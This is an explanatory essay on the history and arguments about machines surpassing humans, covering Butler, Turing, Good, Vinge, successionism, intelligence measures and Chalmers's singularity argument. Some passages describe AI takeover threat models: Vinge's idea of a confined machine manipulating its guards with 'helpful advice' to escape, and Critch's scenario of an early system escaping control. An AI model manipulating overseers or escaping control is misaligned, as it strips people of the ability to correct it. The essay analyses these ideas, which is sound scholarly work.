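# Machines that surpass humans: the prospect, and the ambition to build them

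## Where the idea of machines overtaking humanity comes from

For more than 160 years, writers and scientists have argued that machines will one day surpass the people who make them. The claim appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, on BBC radio in 1951, in the technical literature on computing in the 1960s and at a NASA symposium in 1993. At the end of 2026, some of the most valuable companies in the world are working on artificial intelligence (AI) that would outdo people at almost all mental work.

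The people who claimed that machines would surpass humans meant different things by "surpass". Some were thinking about what machines would be able to do and others about who would be in charge, while a few wondered whether humans would still matter once machines were ahead.

### From Butler to Vinge

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press* dated 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery, less than four years after Darwin published it. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and saw a "mechanical kingdom" developing alongside the plants and animals, but much faster. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things, so small watches, for instance, might one day drive bulky clocks to extinction. He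 expected machines to follow man in "the supremacy of the earth" and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", because engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power would in time serve them as intellect had served humans.

Butler expected people to live on as something like horses or dogs, and to live rather well. Machines would treat them kindly because machines needed people to build, feed and repair them. But Butler pointed out that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and machines were already helping to make other machines. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If readers find this impossible, Butler adds, their servitude has already begun. The tone is satirical, and Butler does not explain how a machine could think. The serious argument is that people improve machines because it suits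 them, and depend on them more each year.

Butler reworked the idea in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Eight decades later, the British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a radio talk for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Both of his reasons concern how clever the machines would become, and he gave no further argument that cleverer machines would take control.

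Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the broadcasts as satire on intellectuals who looked down on machines and feared for their own standing, but also finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951 and concludes that Turing believed in the possibility. Turing was probably not just joking, since he kept making the argument despite public opposition from colleagues. He was cautious about dates, though, saying in another BBC talk on 15 May 1951 that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

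I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, was much bolder. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and he ultimately wanted a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

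Later writers quote the version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines, and Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

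Good's sentence ends with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the dangers of AI, Barrat complains that people who quote the sentence usually leave this condition out. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at the age of eighty-two. Writing in the third person, Good now suspected that the word "survival" in the paper's opening line should be replaced with "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. Good was no longer confident that people would stay in charge, though the definition and the design argument still stood.

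Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea the name by which most people first encountered it, the "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge used "singularity" for the point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought AI might lead there, but so might large computer networks that "wake up", people joined so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biological improvements to the human brain. He also thought that no one could stop it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that banned the work would only ensure that another got there first. He expected confining the machine to fail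 too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would have years, by its own clock, to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

These forecasts have a mixed record on timing. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 1978, or by the end of the twentieth century, though Good had written in 1965 that one was "more probable than not" within the century. A correspondent had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

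### Who is trying to build such machines

At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available AI models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, is trying to catch up, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind. The leading systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

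A machine is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Nobody has built one yet, but many of the people working on it think it is close. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that people there talked of AI systems that improve themselves, each generation building the next, as perhaps a few months away. This is evidence of what the builders expect, but experts' expectations can be far off, as Good's predicted date of 1978 was.

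### Ability, power and moral worth

Humans could lose first place in ability, power or moral worth. Ability is what a being can do. Power is what it controls, including what happens to others. Moral worth is how heavily its interests should weigh when they conflict with someone else's. None of these by itself implies another, though it is easy to slide between them, as Turing did with "therefore".

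Ability, power and moral worth do not always go together. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster, but it controls nothing beyond the board. Its owner decides when it runs, and few people would think the owner wronged it by deleting it. Superior ability, at least of this kind, therefore brings neither power nor moral worth. A hereditary monarch who really rules has power by birth, and may command an army without being its best general or the best at anything else. That power does not make the monarch's pain matter more than a subject's. An infant has almost no ability or power, yet most people hold that its life counts for as much as an adult's.

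These cases show that a high rank of one kind does not guarantee a high rank of another, though it may tend to lead to one. A chess program is clever in only one narrow way, and someone could accept everything above and still believe that a machine able to plan, persuade, trade and invent better than anyone would end up in control. That causal claim needs its own evidence. The infant is also a less comforting example than it looks, because it comes to no harm only when the adults who have power over it care about it. Humans who had lost first place in both ability and power would keep their moral worth, but whether that worth was respected would depend on the machines.

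The founding statements disagree more than they seem to about whether humans would lose power as well as first place in ability. In the May 1951 broadcast, Turing imagined people keeping the machines down by cutting their electricity at strategic moments, and said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In that case humans lose first place in ability but keep power. In his talk to The '51 Society, they lose both. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine concerns only ability, and his proviso that the machine be docile leaves open who would hold power.

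Butler comes close to raising moral worth, but the letter describes virtue. Butler wrote that the machines of the future would know no envy, greed or guilt, and that people would look up to them as models of self-control. Virtue is different from moral worth, since a saint's pain does not count for more than a thief's. Vinge came closer with a rule he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Someone who follows this rule does not decide how to treat a being solely by its rank in ability or power. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

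### Losing control, dying out and joining the machines

Succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to machines, whether or not humans survive. Replacement is succession in which humans also cease to exist. Butler's contented domestic humans have undergone succession but not replacement. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (*Time*, 2026), Marshall warns that the world is nearing a point at which key decisions across society could pass from humans to machines, which would be succession even if everyone went on to live a long life.

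Some people who build AI also distinguish between humanity losing control and humanity dying out. Teslo reports a conversation with an employee of one of the big AI companies, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently once superintelligence arrived. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. This is a single anonymous remark, but it depends on that distinction.

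Losing control to machines may still lead to human extinction. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity will die out because of AI at about 85 percent. About 35 percentage points of this are for an early system that escapes control and causes human extinction. The other 50 are for a slower course in which people gradually cede control as machines take over whole industries, until an economy that no longer needs humans stops supporting them. Critch expected most of this second risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050, so years could separate the loss of control from the last death. The percentages are Critch's personal judgement, and the essay does not derive them from data.

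Critch also supplied the name "successionism", "for lack of a better term". The term is now commonly used in a broad sense, for the view that succession should be welcomed or brought about, which for some supporters includes replacement. Critch used it more narrowly, for foreseeing that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it. This includes people who merely tolerate the outcome, which matters to Critch because a small minority of them could steer an economy towards it. Critch's impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, is that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are content to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, describes it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as a family of ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or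 inevitable. Kulveit accuses its defenders of arguing that some form of succession might one day be good, which is fairly easy to defend, and then behaving as if they had shown that the form now on its way is good.

A newer word, "handoverism", refers only to giving machines control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community support this. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had denied the previous week that he or the company does. Teslo's estimate is not evidence of a rise from Critch's 1 to 10 percent two years earlier, because Critch was guessing how many developers accept human extinction, while Teslo was guessing how many people in a different group favour rule by machines, which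 someone can support because they want humans to survive.

Public statements are often too vague to classify. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) discusses an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over control to it. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humans. He clearly compares humans to the bootloader, but he does not say whether they would still exist afterwards.

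Merger, the joining of human minds with machines through implants or by copying minds into computers, is harder to classify. Its supporters hope that people will become posthumans, descendants of humans or former humans whose capacities far exceed those of anyone alive today. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres quotes the news site Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would give it the world even if that meant human extinction. Torres objects that the label leaves out many technologists who reject a takeover by AI but still want posthumans to supplant the biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

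Whether that amounts to replacement depends on whether the transformed person is still the same person, and on what happens to those who decline. Vinge thought it was the best possible outcome, in which humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly. But he also thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or it would start to repeat itself like a tape loop. When such a mind had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

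## Whether minds can be ranked by intelligence

Predictions that machines will overtake people usually assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not need this assumption, because it requires the machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. If a machine is better than a person at some activities and worse at others, someone has to decide how much each activity counts before ranking them.

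With people the decision matters less, because human abilities tend to go together. People who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of language and spatial thinking. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation the g-factor, for "general intelligence", and IQ tests estimate it from a modest number of tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter warned in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this method could fail with machines. A computer might get a respectable IQ score using a few programs written for the usual types of question, and be almost useless at anything else.

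### A universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would work for any mind. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but guessing two may be better if the coins are biased. An intelligent agent would learn this after enough tosses.

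Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

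Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that guess this way to do well on average, which they do when simple environments get most of the weight.

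On this scale Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can pick up easy patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every possible environment into account and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest, though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the human brain deals with information from the human senses.

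No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence but left building a test to later work, and suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up the task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and argued that without a precise definition, researchers would have no reliable way to measure progress towards general intelligence.

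### How the ranking depends on the weights

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A computer with a built-in command for some environment can describe that environment with a short program, while another computer may need a long one. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore requires a choice of "reference machine", and changing that choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

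Suppose there are just three environments. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the others, and agent B does well in the second and third. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On a second machine, the shortest program for the first environment is 2 bits long and the shortest for the second is 1 bit long.

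| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| B's expected reward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |
| Weights, first machine | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Weights, second machine | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525, slightly more than B. On the second machine, B scores much higher than A, although both agents behave as before.

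Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could happen. A change of machine can multiply or divide each weight by no more than some fixed factor, because the new machine can always run a program that imitates the old one. This limit is some reassurance, but in the toy case the order reverses even though no weight changes by more than a factor of two. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to say which machine is simplest.

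Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. The proof puts almost all the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that departs early therefore scores poorly. In the same way, a version of AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

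They also called these reference machines unnatural. Even given the theorem, some rankings are better than others, and a scale that puts doing nothing near the top is a bad one. But the theorem does mean that the reason for rejecting such a scale has to come from outside the mathematics, from a view about which environments matter.

Legg and Hutter's own view on this is open to doubt. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and probably few of the things people use their intelligence for can be described that briefly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's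 razor as the justification for the formula.

The companies that rank AI models today avoid the theoretical problem by picking a list of tests, and so choose the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests, three of knowledge work and two each of coding, science and general ability. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a rival set of tests that covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They think choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models pay for themselves. So they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable way to find the most useful model for those few sectors, but it would also be reasonable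 to rank the same models differently for other purposes.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term familiar, defined a superintelligence as a mind far ahead of people "in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "of interest" leaves the choice of domains open. He then distinguished three ways a mind could outperform humans, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*.

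A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. For example, a copy of a human mind running on a computer at a thousand times the normal rate could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might prefer to work in a simulated one. Bostrom thought large speed-ups plausible because electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons.

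A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Companies and scientific fields already outperform individuals in this way. A superintelligent one might be an organisation of millions of copies of one capable AI system. It would be best at work that can be divided into parts and done in parallel.

A quality superintelligence can do things that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. A dog given a thousand years would still not follow a proof in geometry, and there may be ideas that people are equally unable to understand.

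Some of these forms are easier to rank than others. A faster copy of a person does at least as well as the original at any purely mental task, and better when there is a deadline, so it ranks higher whatever weights are used. How a collective compares depends heavily on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, where a person running at ten times the speed would be ten times as quick, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. In the discussion below the guide, one reader reported that major advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of organising so many people. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Nobody had data that could separate the two explanations, so it remains unclear how much a very large collective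 would gain from its size. Quality is the hardest to put on a scale, since there is no obvious sense in which one mind's best ideas are twice as good as another's.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, for instance if a very fast mind used its extra time to design a better one. If he is right, it matters less which comes first.

### The objection that there is no ladder

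In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that ranking minds is a mistake because intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures of how animals think but no single scale for ranking them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it does many other things worse than a person. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven. Machines already exceed people in arithmetic and memory and will exceed them in much else, but "no one entity will do all we do better", because any design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones.

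Kelly is right about agents like A and B, where each is better at something and the order depends on the weights. But it does not follow that no mind can be smarter than another. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten because they are better at all of them. Similarly, an agent C that earned 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85 in the three environments would beat both A and B whatever the weights.

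Leike and Hutter's paper poses a problem for this reply, because it shows that no agent can literally be "better at everything". If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that gives full reward from then on for the first agent's choice and nothing for any other. Another environment does the same for the second agent's choice, so neither agent can be at least as good as the other in every environment and better in some. Felten's argument therefore needs a list of tasks. This limits the argument less than it may seem to, because people who disagree about how important chess is compared with cookery can still agree to put both on the list, and nobody would include a world designed to punish one particular player. A reader of Felten's post raised the more practical worry that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while those of intelligence are less well known.

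Bostrom's definition also says "virtually all" domains, which allows for exceptions, but a few exceptions do not matter much. If a machine beats a person by the same margin on ninety-nine tasks and loses by that margin on the hundredth, the person ranks higher overall only when the hundredth task has more than half of the total weight.

Kelly's point about trade-offs does not rule out such a machine either. A general system may lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human player, and it can run the specialised program when it needs to. It is still uncertain whether one system will outperform people at almost everything. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt it. They expect machines to keep an unfamiliar mix of superhuman abilities and surprising failures, because they work so differently from brains,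 and they think people will probably stay ahead at something. In the meantime, they argue, for any formula that reduces such a mix to one number, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They conclude that a brilliant IQ score does not show that a system has general intelligence, and that a ridiculous mistake does not show that it lacks it, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it.

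A second reply to Kelly holds even if no machine is ever better at everything. Kelly observes that after two hundred years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone. But factory owners and farmers bought machines that did one task, such as spinning cotton or threshing grain, and the people who had done that work lost it. Someone choosing between a person and a machine for a job cares only about the tasks in that job and what each would cost. So machines can replace people in one occupation after another without anyone settling whether the machines are more intelligent overall.

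### The objection to the word "superhuman"

*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) criticizes the word "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that the word treats being human as a matter of performing tasks, so that whatever performs them better must be more than human. She fears that people who get used to talking this way will come to think less of their own agency and of everything in their lives that is not a task.

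Part of Vallor's argument is a claim about what machines can do. Vallor wrote in May 2024 that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, which is harder to defend now that AI systems carry out long projects and solve famous problems in mathematics. The other part would hold even if machines did every task better, since a machine might do them all without feeling anything. Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" encourages people to go from comparing ability to comparing worth, though this is easier to notice when the speaker names the task, as in "superhuman at chess".

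But replacing the word "superhuman" would not answer Bengio's warning that people might lose control to such systems. A machine without empathy or an inner life could still take over work or decisions from people, and its lack of empathy is unlikely to make this safer. Vallor agrees that putting powerful and unpredictable AI into defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous. She is right that this argument does not need the word "superhuman".

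### What current systems do well and badly

Researchers call the uneven abilities of today's AI "jagged intelligence". *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the term as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. The boundary has moved a long way during 2026, and some apparent weaknesses in the models were due to how people tested them.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts an AI system into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly on the test. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the foundation's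 official software. OpenAI then changed two settings so that Sol kept its earlier reasoning as it played and condensed its record when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of that game, and its score on the whole test tripled.

The next model showed the same gap. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's software it scored 99.9 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 percent, again with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Anyone who wants to rank these models against people has to decide whether the surrounding software is part of the mind. It probably should be if the aim is to predict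 what the systems will do in the world, because companies will run them with whatever software works best.

Professional work is a harder test. When Kan, Megalaa and Patel released GDPx on 2 November 2026, the best model scored only 12 percent. The models fail most of the tasks, but that doesn't show that people are ahead unless human experts did better on the same tasks. A single model's ability also varies by field. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

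Some of the remaining weaknesses are hard to measure. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and asked whether it was artificial general intelligence, which he took to mean being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His answer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is "almost". From a single request, and with no public instructions to follow, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. Told to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it.

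It did less well when he asked for a fun and engaging website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the finished site, which he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently without checking what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He was unsure whether to blame the model's judgement, a difference in taste or his own vague instructions.

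## Why people expect machines to surpass humans

The faults Mollick found in Fable 5.2 may disappear with the next model or may last, and nobody can tell which from the faults themselves. People who expect machines to surpass humans at nearly everything usually rely on a more general argument that starts with the brain.

### Why human ability is probably not a ceiling

Brains are made of ordinary matter. Neurons pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, and disturbing those signals, as a stroke or an anaesthetic does, disturbs thinking too. So at least one kind of physical system has human abilities. Nobody has found a law of nature that limits those abilities to living cells, or that makes it impossible to outperform the best humans.

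It would also be an odd coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the human level. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival, with a small energy supply and in a head that had to fit through a birth canal. Chip designers work under different constraints. The table compares the brain with the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022 to train and run AI systems.

| | Human brain | One H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
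| Parts | about 86 billion neurons | 80 billion transistors |
| Speed of each part | up to a few hundred signals a second | nearly 2 billion cycles a second |
| Size | about 1.3 litres | about 8 square centimetres of silicon |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 700 watts |

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while the optical cables that connect chips carry them at about 200 million. The brain needs far less power, since one H100 can use as much as 35 brains and a large AI system needs thousands of chips. But a brain is limited to 20 watts, and a company can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, as much as fifty million brains.

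The comparison supports the claim that the limits on a brain's speed and size do not apply to machines. It does not prove that an existing chip could think as well as a person, because one neuron does much more than one transistor, and fast hardware is no use without the right software.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned the case for superintelligence into a formal argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

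1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a person can accept the argument without expecting superintelligence in the near future. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

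He supports premise 1 in two ways. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it much faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Our existence doesn't rule this out, since only planets where intelligence evolved would have anyone to make the argument.

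Some critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that brains depend on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since the argument does not require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. That is fair here, because a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood the work. He takes most seriously the objection that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways that no machine could copy. He is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is not physical, but finds little evidence for this one.

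Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain simulation by itself, since a perfect simulation of an average brain would be only as intelligent as that brain. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

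Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2026 he still held that machines will surpass humans, but through methods other than language models. He also regards succession as inevitable. He had explained his doubts about language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has goals, predicts what will happen and keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

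If language models could only imitate, Sutton's objection would resemble Chalmers's point about brain simulation, since a better imitation of people is not a better thinker than people. The models have solved open problems in mathematics, which counts against this simple version of the objection because there was no human answer to imitate. But companies train these models partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to what Sutton recommends. His complaint that a finished model does not keep learning from experience is harder to answer. Even if he is right, premise 1 could still be true, because it does not say which method will work.

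All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, such as a nuclear war, or a shortage of energy or money. People could also lose interest in building more intelligent machines or forbid it, and the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interest. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or active prevention, was most likely to stop the process. He did not count a failure of the method as a defeater, which keeps the conclusion from being trivially true.

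### How an intelligence explosion would work

Premise 3 is Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing AI could design a machine better than itself. That machine would be a better designer too, and could design an even better one. If each machine does so, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence.

The weak point is the assumption that a more intelligent designer can always make a proportionate further improvement, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is better than its designer, but the sequence never gets more than about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability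 can lead to large differences in what people design. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done.

The argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, as long as people can start the process. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they depend on that ability, or that good programmers can build systems that have them. So a machine that was good enough at AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if it was still worse than people at many other things. Whether wisdom, for example, would improve along with programming is a separate question.

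Good's argument leaves open how fast all this would happen. Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes one year, and that each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The first n doublings then take

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) years,

or simply n years if r is 1.

| Multiple r | Years for 5 doublings (32 times the ability) | Years for 10 (about 1,000 times) | Years for 20 (about a million times) | Years for any number |
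|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | less than 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | less than 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 | no limit |

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.5 times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take no more than two years. With a multiple of 1, growth is exponential. With a multiple of 1.2, growth never stops, but the tenth doubling takes about five years and the twentieth about thirty-two. Any multiple below 1 limits the total time, but the limit can be long, such as a hundred years for a multiple of 0.99.

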